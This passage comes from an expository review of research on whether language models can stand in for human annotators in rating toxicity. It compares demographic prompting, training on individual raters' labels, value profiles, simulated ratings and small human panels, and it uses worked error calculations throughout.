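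The two studies also start from different baselines. Occhipinti and colleagues read the model's probabilities for five answer options, so their prompts produced a distribution even without a profile. Adding a profile therefore could not improve the results merely by turning a single yes or no into a percentage. Their models also answered immediately and received at most two attributes per profile, while Wang and colleagues' models reasoned in writing and received every attribute on record. POPQUORN is the only dataset used in both studies. To test whether reasoning prevents the harm to minority groups, researchers would need to ask for each group's percentage with and without the reasoning step, and report the error for each group separately.

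## Does training on real ratings work better than naming a group?

Models trained on real ratings usually predict ratings better than models that are only prompted with the name of a group. Prompting relies on what a model has already learned about the group, while training also teaches it how people answered a particular question about particular texts. Most of the improvement comes from learning the task and the habits of individual raters. Demographics add little, especially for people whose ratings were not in the training data.

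### How a model learns to predict a rater's label

Each training example consists of a text, some information about a rater, and the label that rater gave. The model assigns a probability to every possible label, and training adjusts the model to make the rater's label more likely. If two raters disagree about a comment, the training data contains the same text twice with different labels. The model can predict both labels correctly only if the information about the two raters differs.

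Researchers have tried several kinds of information:

| Information about the rater | Invented example | Does it help with a new person? |
|---|---|---|
| None | the comment alone | the model predicts the same label for everyone |
| Demographics | a woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree | only if similar people rate similarly |
| Identifier | rater 72 | no, because the number means nothing until the model has seen her ratings |
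| Past ratings | five comments she has already rated | yes, once she has rated a few texts |
| Description of values | tolerates swearing but objects to stereotypes | yes, if she or her past ratings supply it |

### Known raters and new ones

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three kinds. It combined five collections with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had all given their age, gender, race and education. The collections were the offensiveness and politeness parts of POPQUORN, DICES-350, and two covering the intimacy and sentiment of tweets. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a base model, on the text alone, the text with demographics, the text with an identifier, and the text with both. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different random seeds. For comparison, they also prompted the instruction-tuned version without training it.

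In one test, the model predicted how people would rate new texts after training on their other ratings. Adding demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks, but adding an identifier for each person improved them much more. Adding both worked about as well as adding the identifier alone, so demographics provided almost no information about these people beyond what the model had learned from their ratings.

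The other test used new raters. Trained models still did better than prompted ones, but those given demographics did only negligibly better than those given the text alone. This is a fairly direct test of demographics, because most of the texts had appeared in training with other people's ratings. The models could learn from those ratings how people in general rated each text, and mainly needed to predict how the new raters would differ.

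Demographics helped with known raters but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognise individuals. Among the 262 offensiveness raters, 17 were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his profile was enough to identify him. When the researchers looked separately at raters with unique profiles and those with the most common profiles, they found the largest gains for the unique profiles and no consistent or substantial gain for the common ones.

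The researchers also mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. This is hard to rule out from the data, because nobody else in the collection shares those profiles. Even if it is true, it would not help anyone simulate a new member of a common group.

### Predicting a group's average

These results are about individual ratings, and a model could learn something about groups without predicting individuals any better. The main score was macro F1, which is based on the single label predicted for each person and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Suppose that 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of one group would rate a comment 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively, and that the shares in another group would be 40%, 20%, 18%, 14% and 8%. The average ratings are 2.0 and 2.3, about as far apart as those of Black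 and White raters in POPQUORN, but the most likely rating is 1 in both groups. A model with perfect information about both distributions would predict 1 for everyone and score no better than a model with no information about the groups.

Orlikowski and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings, but they pooled all of a text's raters and used only the test with known raters. On texts that divided people, giving the model raters' demographics brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones, and giving it their identifiers helped more. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a model that sees only the text predicts the same label for every rater.

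The test with new raters was also small. For offensiveness, the researchers trained the model on 183 people and tested it on 53. For DICES, they trained it on 86 and tested it on 25. That is too few people for a model to learn much about how a group's deviation varies from text to text. To find out whether training improves estimates of group averages, researchers would need to average the predicted probabilities for many new members of each group and compare the result with the group's real average. The earlier study of the ecological fallacy also scored individual predictions, so it didn't answer this question either.

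### What past ratings reveal

A model can learn about a new person from some of that person's ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the decoder, either the ratings themselves or a value profile, a written description of the values that might explain them. Another language model, the encoder, wrote the profile from the same ratings. The decoder then predicted the person's remaining ratings. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B as the decoder, training it on half of the raters and testing it on the other half.

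They measured how much each kind of information reduced the decoder's average loss:

I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R)

Here H(Y | X) is the loss when the decoder is given only the text X, and H(Y | X, R) is the loss when it is also given information R about the rater. For a single rating, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder assigned to the rater's actual answer. For example, if p is 0.40 from the text alone and 0.60 with past ratings, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.51, a gain of 0.41. If a value profile raises p to 0.54 instead, the gain is 0.30, so the profile preserves about 74% of the useful information in the past ratings.

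Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the useful information on all four of the larger datasets, including toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues and DICES-990. Demographics usually gave a small and statistically insignificant gain, even when the decoder received every attribute on record. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation predicted answers well. The choice of encoder also mattered, as profiles written by two smaller Gemma 2 models brought no significant improvement on DICES.

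The 70% is a share of what this decoder could learn from past ratings, which is far from everything that distinguishes one rater from another. It is also unclear how much the profiles have to do with values. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES raters into two groups by their profiles, the groups alone preserved 60% of the useful information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to negativity. A single number for each person's general strictness might have preserved nearly as much. The toxicity data needed more groups, whose profiles mentioned specific issues such as profanity and stereotypes.

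When the researchers sorted the DICES raters into four profile groups, each group had a similar mix of demographics. Even two profile groups predicted ratings better than country did. In the toxicity data, four profile groups predicted ratings better than the importance of religion, the best single demographic attribute. These comparisons favour profiles somewhat, because the researchers used some of each person's own ratings to assign that person to a profile group, whereas demographic categories use none.

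Some strong predictors of toxicity ratings aren't useful for simulation. *Who and What?* (2026) found that only two rater characteristics were linked to toxicity ratings in all three of its data splits: whether the person thought the particular comment was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed. To learn either, a researcher would have to show the rater the comment, and could then ask how toxic it was.

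### When demographics help a trained model

Two studies from 2026 give more support for using demographics. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split the Measuring Hate Speech data into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. For each split, they trained a small classifier with and without demographics and tested both versions on new comments rated by new people. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

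With three labels (hateful, unclear and not hateful), demographics helped more when people disagreed little about the training comments (correlation with the gain of −0.32) but a lot about the test comments (+0.26). The gain was also larger with more training data and when the training set included more of the test raters' demographic combinations. When the researchers removed the "unclear" label, disagreement among the test raters no longer mattered, probably because most of it had involved that label. With three labels, these conditions together explained only 19% of the variation in the gain.

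In one favourable split, adding demographics raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffling the profiles among the raters gave 64.5. The model had therefore learned something about how people with different profiles rate. But on a split where the test raters disagreed little, adding demographics made no difference.

Cai and Zafarani also compared prompted and trained models directly. The figures are AUC scores for predicting individual labels:

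| Model | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with demographics | Offensiveness, text only | Offensiveness, with demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 73.0 | 70.8 | 60.7 | 53.8 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, prompted | 77.0 | 76.2 | 66.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, trained | 85.5 | 86.1 | 61.4 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 87.1 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 68.6 |
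| BERTweet, trained | 87.1 | 87.2 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

On hate speech, the trained models beat much larger prompted ones by eight points or more, and nearly all of that advantage came from training on the text. Adding demographics improved results by 0.1 to 0.6 points. On offensiveness, it improved them by 2.4 to 7.5 points, which the researchers attribute to the small number of texts and the high disagreement in POPQUORN. But the offensiveness test used raters the models had already seen in training, unlike the hate speech test. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) counts 177 different profiles among POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness raters, so many profiles match only one rater. Much of the larger gain could therefore come from recognising individuals.

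Cai and Zafarani's own method applies demographics selectively. A text-only model makes the first prediction, and a second component corrects it according to the rater's profile:

z = z_text + α · r

Here z_text is the text model's score, r is the demographic correction, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the text model's uncertainty. With the researchers' settings for BERTweet on hate speech, a comment that the text model scores as 95% likely to be hateful gets about 4% of the correction, while one at 60% gets nearly all of it. Scaling the correction this way raised the AUC to 87.4 on hate speech and 75.7 on offensiveness. The gains were mostly on comments that raters disagreed on, and the correction sometimes made predictions worse when raters were unanimous. The scaling may not be essential, though, because applying the full correction to every hate speech comment gave a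 slightly higher AUC of 87.5.

### Learned representations of raters

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that earlier studies found little benefit because they tested one attribute at a time or had too few ratings per person to train a separate output for each rater. Their method converts a rater's full set of attributes into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for people who give the same label to a text and less similar for people who disagree. The model then combines a person's list with the text to predict that person's label.

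The method reached F1 scores of 0.725 on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and 0.645 on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, compared with 0.415 and 0.486 for a text-only model. The gap is misleading because the text-only model did worse than labelling every text as hateful or toxic, which would have scored about 0.60 and 0.62. When both used RoBERTa as the text encoder instead, the method scored 0.710 and 0.645, and the text-only model scored 0.702 and 0.613. The text-only models were also trained on majority labels but tested on individual ones, so a fairer comparison would train a text-only model on the individual ratings.

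Most of the test raters had also appeared in training, because the researchers held out texts but not people. Their reported numbers imply that this was true of all but one of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test. Eight or nine attributes can easily identify someone in a pool of that size. The results therefore show that detailed profiles help when a dataset has about 20 ratings from each of many people, but they don't contradict the finding that demographics fail to help with new raters.

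Zhang and Çöltekin also use the map to judge which attributes matter. On average, 63% of a hate speech rater's 50 nearest neighbours had the same level of education as the rater, compared with 24% expected by chance. Education had the highest ratio of observed to chance matches in both datasets, which they take as evidence that it is strongly associated with differences in ratings. But the model calculates each position from the rater's attributes, so people with the same education would tend to be close together even before training, and the right comparison would be with an untrained map.

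### A model with demographic specialists

Xu and colleagues built the demographic structure into the model itself. Their DEM-MoE is a mixture of experts, a network with several small subnetworks ("experts") and a component that decides which of them to use. It combines the text with learned representations of the rater and the rater's demographics into one input x, scores every expert, and uses the best two or three:

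h = Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, pⱼ is its weight, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. A final layer converts h into a rating. The researchers do not assign an expert to each group. They let the model learn which to use, with training penalties that encourage the experts to specialise and different groups to use different ones.

The tests of DEM-MoE used POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, DICES-350, the toxicity data, and a new dataset in which 589 people rated how well doctors talked to patients. On toxicity, DEM-MoE had a lower average error than five other models for every demographic attribute. On offensiveness, it did so for every attribute except race. On DICES, where demographics predicted the ratings poorly, a trained Llama 3.1 8B did best.

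The trained Llama again had lower error than a prompted, untrained version. Averaged over the published figures for each attribute, its error was 0.69 points on offensiveness and 0.77 on toxicity, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for the untrained version. But the trained version also received demographics, while the untrained one saw only the text, so some of the improvement may come from the demographics rather than the training.

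DEM-MoE was also tested partly on raters who were in its training data. In the offensiveness data, 92% of raters appeared in both training and testing, and in the toxicity data 40% did. The model learns a separate representation of each person, which could account for some of its success. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each text, DEM-MoE predicted the pool's average toxicity rating about as well as the other leading models did, despite its advantage in predicting individuals.

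### Filling gaps with simulated ratings

Small groups have too few ratings to train a model well, so Xu and colleagues tried adding simulated ones. They told four instruction-tuned models to adopt a rater's demographic profile, explain their judgement in a sentence or two and give a rating. The table shows the average error, with a scale of 1 to 3 for DICES and 1 to 5 for the other tasks:

| Prediction | Offensiveness | Toxicity | DICES | Politeness | Doctors |
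|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's average rating every time | 0.815 | 1.045 | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.778 | 0.927 | 0.488 | 0.933 | 1.015 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.096 | 1.269 | 0.878 | 1.121 | 0.989 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.449 | 1.373 | 1.113 | 0.956 | 1.028 |
| QwQ 32B | 1.068 | 1.178 | 0.553 | 1.350 | 1.071 |

Always guessing the dataset's average rating beat the simulated ratings in 16 of 20 cases. Llama was the best model, and its ratings correlated moderately with people's on offensiveness (0.47) and toxicity (0.41). Its low error on DICES overstates how well it matched people's ratings, because the correlation there was only 0.20. If few raters answered "unsure", always giving the more common of the other two answers would have had an error of about 0.6. The researchers conclude that demographic prompts help models approximate human ratings, but they don't report testing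 the same four models without a profile.

They found no general gap in accuracy between large and small groups, with a few exceptions, such as politeness raters who had not finished high school. That is only weakly reassuring, because most of this kind of error comes from differences between individuals. If a model's errors for a group average zero and have a standard deviation of one point, the average absolute error is 0.80. If the model also rates every text 0.3 points too high for that group, the average absolute error rises only to 0.83. A model could therefore misjudge a small group by as much as the gap between Black and White raters in POPQUORN and still seem about as accurate for that group as for a large one.

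Xu and colleagues then added ratings simulated by Llama to DEM-MoE's training data. They tried four ways of choosing the simulated raters. In three, they drew profiles at random and varied how many ratings they added to each text: half as many as it already had, the same number, or enough to match the text with the most ratings in the dataset. In the fourth, they grouped real raters by demographics and rating habits, then chose some typical members of a group and some people from very different groups.

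They also tried three ways of combining simulated and real ratings. The model trained on simulated ratings first and real ones afterwards, on both together with equal weight, or on both together with a separate weight for each simulated rating. The weight was higher if Llama had matched similar people well and if the person's group was rare. Other things being equal, a simulated rating from a group that made up 2% of the raters counted ten times as much as one from a group that made up 20%. This gives small groups more influence, but it also magnifies any error in how Llama simulates them.

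Mixing real and simulated ratings, with or without special weights, helped on offensiveness and DICES. It helped little on politeness and not at all on the ratings of doctors. The researchers tried 12 combinations for each dataset, so the best one would probably look a little better than real data alone even if mixing had no effect.

Adding random profiles also helped more than adding carefully chosen ones. This suggests that the benefit came from having more training data, and that simulated ratings without any profile might have worked just as well. The simulated ratings were originally meant to help the groups with the fewest real ratings, but the published errors are averages over demographic groups, so they don't show whether those groups gained anything. Xu and colleagues recommend using simulated ratings sparingly on personal subjects like medical care, and never as a substitute for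 real ones.

### The ratings that training requires

All these methods need ratings from the people or groups they simulate. An identifier is useless until the person it refers to has rated something, and a value profile based on past ratings needs at least a few. Demographic models need ratings from many members of each group, preferably with the same combinations of attributes as the people they will simulate.

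Training on real ratings requires only a modest number of ratings from an existing pool of raters. A model that has learned from about 20 ratings per person can predict how the same people would rate thousands of new comments. With small groups, the main difficulty is finding enough members to take part. A developer who has no ratings from a group can't train a model on its views or check whether a prompted model gets them right.

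## When does a model estimate a group's view better than a few human raters?

A developer who wants to know what a small group thinks of a text may have ratings from only two or three of its members, and their average is an unreliable guide to the whole group's opinion. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a language model can do better. In their main experiment, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is the strongest case for using a model in place of human raters, but it applies only to estimating the share of a group that would call a text toxic, and the advantage disappears once more members rate the text. Most models were also worse than people at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ over particular comments.

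### Three ways to estimate one number

Amin and colleagues ask the model what percentage of women would call a comment toxic or very toxic, a form of perspective-taking, rather than telling it to answer as a woman. People can answer the same question, and women can also say whether they find the comment toxic themselves. All three methods estimate f, the share of the whole group that would call the comment toxic, so researchers can compare their errors directly.

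Suppose that each of k estimates equals f + b + rᵢ. Here b is the bias, an error that all the estimates share, and rᵢ is a random error that averages zero and has a variance of V. The random errors may be correlated, for example because people follow the same news or because two models learned from the same websites. If γ is the correlation between any two of them, the sum of the k random errors has a variance of kV + k(k − 1)γV. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average, and adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the average estimate m:

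E[(m − f)²] = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The first two set a floor that no amount of averaging can lower.

Members' own ratings are the simplest case. If the raters are a random sample of the group, their ratings have no bias and no correlation. Each rating is 1 (toxic) or 0 (not toxic), so V is f(1 − f) and the error of k ratings is f(1 − f)/k.

In an invented example, 30% of a group finds a text toxic, so a single member's rating has an error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model guesses the share with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, for an error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. People who guess the share have a bias of −0.2, a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.2. If the model's repeated answers have a correlation of 0.5, the errors are:

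| Answers averaged | Members' own ratings | People guessing the share | Model guessing the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2100 | 0.0800 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 0.0525 | 0.0560 | 0.0463 |
| 5 | 0.0420 | 0.0544 | 0.0460 |
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0512 | 0.0455 |

The model's first answer estimates the group's view more accurately than the average of four members' ratings (error 0.0525), but less accurately than the average of five (0.042). Asking the model again and averaging its answers barely helps, because most of its error is bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

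The number of raters that a model can match also depends on the text. It equals f(1 − f) divided by the model's error, or 0.21/0.05 = 4.2 in the example. If the model's error stayed the same, the number would be 5 for an evenly split group. It would be 0.95 if 95% of the group agreed, so a single rater would do slightly better than the model. In practice, the model's error is probably also smaller when most of the group agrees.

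Sampling a model a thousand times gives a stable average, which is easy to mistake for an accurate one. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but 60% of a model's simulated respondents do. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and with 18 or more it is too narrow around the wrong value to include the true one.

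To address this, they take similar questions that people have already answered and find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still usually contain the human averages. They interpret this number as how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. It varied considerably between models and subjects. To calculate it, a developer needs human answers to the similar questions, but not to the new one.

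### Testing the estimates on 120 comments

The main data come from Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. They drew 120 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech data, half attacking women and half attacking men, with equal numbers from the lowest, middle and highest third of predicted toxicity. They asked 274 women and 272 men for their own ratings of 24 comments each, which gave about 55 ratings per comment from each gender. They treated the share who answered "toxic" or "very toxic" as the true value. Another 258 people estimated what percentage of women, men or both would give those answers.

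Amin and colleagues added ratings and estimates from 97 non-binary people and asked models from the GPT, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families the same questions. The models ranged from one with 1 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Like the human participants, they received definitions of toxic language and of each point on the scale, but they never saw anyone's ratings.

To measure the error of small panels, the researchers repeatedly drew between one and ten answers per comment and compared their average with the true value. For all three genders, a single answer from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison was more accurate than a single person's guess. For women, one GPT answer had about the same error as the average of three to five women's own ratings. Real panels can include few enough women for the model to be more accurate. A panel of five people from the general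 public, the size that Kumar and colleagues used, would usually include only two or three.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the researchers drew the small panels from the same ratings that defined the true value. This matters little with 55 ratings per comment, but it matters more for the non-binary group, which has only about 15. So few ratings also make the measured "true value" imprecise. If 60% of non-binary people would call a comment toxic, the share in a sample of 15 has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so even a perfect estimate would often look wrong.

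Whether a model beat human perspective-takers depended on its family and size, and some mid-sized models did better than larger ones from another family. Adding definitions to the prompt generally improved the two open GPT models, but adding three comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 worse. Someone who picks a model without checking it against human ratings can't assume that it will be as accurate as three to five raters.

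Language models had an even larger advantage over individual raters in a study of social norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate it is to, for example, laugh at a job interview or sing in a park. Each person rated 50 of 555 situations on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the real averages than any participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than 96% to 99% of participants.

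The participants had a different task, however. They gave their own opinions, so anyone who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. The result shows how far one person's opinion usually lies from the average, not that people are bad at predicting what others think. GPT-4.5 also made some odd errors, such as rating the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. The errors of all four models were correlated, which limits how much averaging the models' ratings can help. Amin and colleagues likewise found only modest gains from mixing model families, and the mixtures were often less accurate than the best single model.

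### Why people guess worse than they rate

People who guess a group's ratings are easier for a model to outperform than group members who give their own. Duan and colleagues found that when both cost the same, guesses had a larger error than direct ratings at every budget. The guesses varied less but had much more bias. People underestimated how many would object to toxic comments and overestimated how many would object to harmless ones. Amin and colleagues report a negative bias for people overall, so the underestimates outweighed the overestimates.

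Outsiders' guesses about a group's ratings become useful when members of the group are expensive to recruit. If one woman's rating costs as much as ten men's guesses about women, and the budget covers only one woman, it is better to buy the ten guesses. Asking the men to estimate men's and women's reactions side by side improved their guesses about women. The most accurate method on small budgets used one to three ratings from the group itself to correct many cheap guesses. Direct ratings alone were usually best when the budget was large.

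The error formula suggests that averaging a model's estimate with a few members' ratings could also make it more accurate. In the invented example, three members' ratings have an error of 0.07 and the model's answer has an error of 0.05. Weighting each in inverse proportion to its error gives the model 58% of the weight and reduces the error to 0.029, about the same as with seven ratings alone. The right weights depend on the model's typical error for the group, which a developer can learn only from texts that enough members have rated.

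People were also less accurate when guessing about another gender, especially when women guessed about men. Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting the bias into a mistaken picture of who belongs to the group and a mistaken judgement of how those people would react. If both parts are −0.1, the squared bias is 0.04, twice the total from squaring each part separately. If one is −0.1 and the other +0.1, they cancel. They suggest that people's two errors tend to go in the same direction. An older person might picture the few young people they know and also misread slang that those few would understand. A model's two errors would have separate causes, the first mainly its training text and the second its later training and the prompt.

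The explanation is plausible, but the experiments measure only the total error. The closest evidence is a comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning cut the variance of Gemma 3 12B's estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the size of its bias from 0.009 to 0.098. This comparison doesn't separate the two parts of the bias.

The base model's tiny average bias is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers average signed errors over all the comments. A model that guesses 20 percentage points too high on half of the comments and 20 too low on the rest has an average bias of zero but a squared error of 0.04. The total squared error is a better guide, and by that measure the instruction-tuned models did better than the base model when each model gave one answer.

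### Narrower and less common groups

Amin and colleagues asked sixteen models to estimate what share of college-educated people, of college-educated women, and of college-educated Black or Latino women would call a reply in the DICES chatbot conversations unsafe. Every model's error grew each time the group narrowed. Error was also generally higher for less common racial and age groups. It was higher for Black raters than for White raters, for example. The researchers attribute this to sparse or stereotyped training text about these groups.

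Some of the increase would appear even if the models were equally accurate for every group, because smaller groups have fewer raters to measure the models against. The same people rated every conversation in this part of DICES, so a few unusually strict raters in a small group can also shift its apparent opinion on every conversation and make the model look biased.

A narrower group with fewer raters is not always harder to estimate. When the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with a high school education or less, error fell for several models even though the number of raters shrank at each step. DICES has no human guesses to compare with, so the results show where models get worse but not whether people would do better.

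### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Turning on a model's built-in reasoning often made its estimates less accurate, which Amin and colleagues call the "reasoning paradox". They read some of the written reasoning about non-binary people and found that it tended to start with how many people would object and end with whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. For a comment containing the words "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen 3 32B's reasoning was that non-binary people are not men and so were not the target. It estimated that 42% of them would call the comment toxic, when the real figure was 89%.

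This drift mostly lowered the estimates, so whether it improved accuracy depended on a model's estimate without reasoning. On average, non-binary raters called 63% of the comments toxic. Qwen 3 8B estimated 79% without reasoning, and reasoning made it more accurate by lowering that figure. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano started at 61% and 59%, and reasoning made them less accurate. The effect of demographic profiles on offensiveness ratings depended on the starting level in the same way.

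The prompt may contribute to the drift because it defines five kinds of toxic language and calls for an estimate "based on the definitions". Comparing the same models with and without reasoning on a prompt that omits the definitions would show how much of the drift comes from the instructions.

How a model was trained may matter more than whether it reasons step by step. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On texts that divided human raters, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 9 of 50 comparisons. But prompting the ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions in 35 of 50. The researchers also read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the labelling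 guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's output took account of people's different backgrounds.

These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning about demographics slightly improves some estimates. But their prompt set fixed steps, including an estimate for a broad pool of raters, and nearly all the models had built-in reasoning turned off. The steps kept the reasoning focused on people's reactions, whereas Amin and colleagues' experiment didn't restrict how the models reasoned.

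Wang and colleagues' own figures support this explanation. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 without demographic profiles and measured the squared error of their estimates of how many raters would be offended:

| Model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.067 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.047 |

Free reasoning made one model worse and left the other unchanged, while the fixed steps improved both. The comparison covers only two models, and the prompts differed in other ways, but it suggests that the content of a model's reasoning matters more than whether it reasons at all.

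### Does the model know the group or only the text?

A model can estimate a group's opinion accurately by predicting how people in general would rate the text, without capturing how that group differs from others. Suppose that 40% of men and 50% of women would call a comment toxic, and a model answers 45% whichever group the prompt names. Its squared error is 0.0025 for both groups, about what we would expect from averaging the ratings of 100 randomly chosen women.

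Ratings from people outside the group are another alternative to the model, and their error can be calculated the same way. Using 20 men's own ratings to estimate the women's share gives a squared error of 0.012 from sampling and 0.01 from the gap between the groups. The total of 0.022 is about the error expected from 11 women's ratings, and less than half the model's error in the first example. Amin and colleagues compare models with men's guesses about women but not with men's own ratings, which may be a better substitute when the groups differ little.

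They did test whether models know how groups differ. For each comment, they subtracted one group's true share from another's, did the same with the estimates, and correlated the two sets of differences. A model that gives every group the same number gets no credit. The people in this comparison each estimated the share for their own gender:

| Estimator | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
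|---|---|---|
| People | 0.265 | 0.312 |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 0.313 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 0.199 | 0.075 |

For women and men, the best models did as well as human raters. GPT-5.1 reached 0.343 with moderate reasoning, so some reasoning may help a model tell groups apart even where it makes estimates of the overall level less accurate. For men and non-binary people, only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human result.

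The human advantage on the second pair is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers report a 2% to 3% probability that chance would produce gaps this large between people and the weaker models. Those figures match a test that counts only differences in people's favour. Counting differences in either direction raises them to about 4% to 6%. The study also compared people with 19 models, which makes it more likely that some gaps this large arose by chance. Because there were few non-binary raters, part of each "true" difference is noise, which lowers every correlation in that column.

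Neither people nor models could predict differences between women's and non-binary people's ratings. Amin and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agree, because the true differences had a standard deviation of only 0.032. But with 15 non-binary raters per comment, sampling error alone would normally produce a spread of about 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The groups may well agree, but these data aren't enough to show it.

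A useful further check would be to ask the model what percentage of people in general would call each comment toxic. If these answers were as close to women's ratings as its answers about women, naming the group would not have made the estimates more accurate.

### What a percentage leaves out

An accurate percentage fully describes how a group splits on a yes-or-no question, but it leaves out much of the split on a five-point scale. In one group, 40% might find a comment very toxic while everyone else finds it very healthy. In another, 40% might find it toxic while the rest are unsure. Both groups would have the same percentage, although the first is far more divided. A percentage also doesn't show whether the people who object all belong to a minority within the group. An estimate that 20% of women object could be accurate even if most Black women object.

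Low variance makes a model a good estimator of a group's average view, but it is a fault when the model simulates individuals, because nearly identical answers for every member hide the differences between them. Amin and colleagues recognise that reproducing the full range of opinion is harder than estimating an average, and regard an accurate average as a first step. Their results therefore support asking a model for a group's percentage, but not treating a hundred simulated members as a hundred people.

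## Can simulated raters replace a diverse human pool?

A model that estimates a group's average opinion well can take over part of the work of a diverse pool of raters. It can reduce the number of human ratings needed for an estimate and suggest possible harms for people to check. But people also notice harms that nobody thought to ask about, and taking part can give them some influence over a system that affects them. Simulated raters can't provide that influence, and a developer still needs ratings from a group to know how well they represent it.

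### What a diverse pool provides

Suppose a platform pays 200 members of a religious minority to rate comments about their festivals. Their ratings show what share of the group objects to such comments. One rater might also recognise a harmless-looking phrase as a local insult that the platform had not known to look for. If the raters can question the rules or refuse to continue, they also have some say in how the platform treats them.

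Averages can hide the harms that a diverse pool discovers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a single sensitive rater, often from an underrepresented group, may be the one who spots offensive content. If only 2% of a group know what a phrase means, an estimate that 98% find it harmless can be accurate and still miss the problem. A panel of five has a 10% chance of including someone who knows the phrase, and a panel of 100 has an 87% chance.

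Asking a model 100 times doesn't improve the odds in the same way. A model that learned the phrase in training may flag it on the first attempt, but one that didn't will probably miss it every time. A model could therefore beat a small panel at spotting insults that people have often written about, but miss new or purely local ones.

Simulated raters can help find possible harms even if they don't represent anyone accurately. The only downside of a false alarm is the time a person spends checking it. Giving models short invented biographies has widened the range of harms they suggest more than giving them demographic labels has. But if no simulated rater objects to a comment, that is weak evidence that no real reader would.

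### Why developers want to replace raters

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explored using models in place of human participants. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned demographic diversity and six mentioned protecting people from harm. One paper estimated that a model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on Mechanical Turk. Ten of the 16 were in favour of the idea, five were mixed and one was critical. The researchers started with prominent proposals and followed their citations, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

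The last two motives are especially relevant to harmful text. Members of small groups are hard to recruit, and abusive comments often target them, so they would have to read abuse about themselves to rate it.

Some organisations already use models in place of participants. The three products in the review, OpinioAI, Synthetic Users and User Persona, offer simulated participants for market and user research. The example closest to safety work is a method by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, which trains a chatbot to be harmless using a model's feedback instead of new human labels. That model applies written principles and doesn't simulate members of any group. None of these four examples uses simulated group members to help decide which comments a platform removes.

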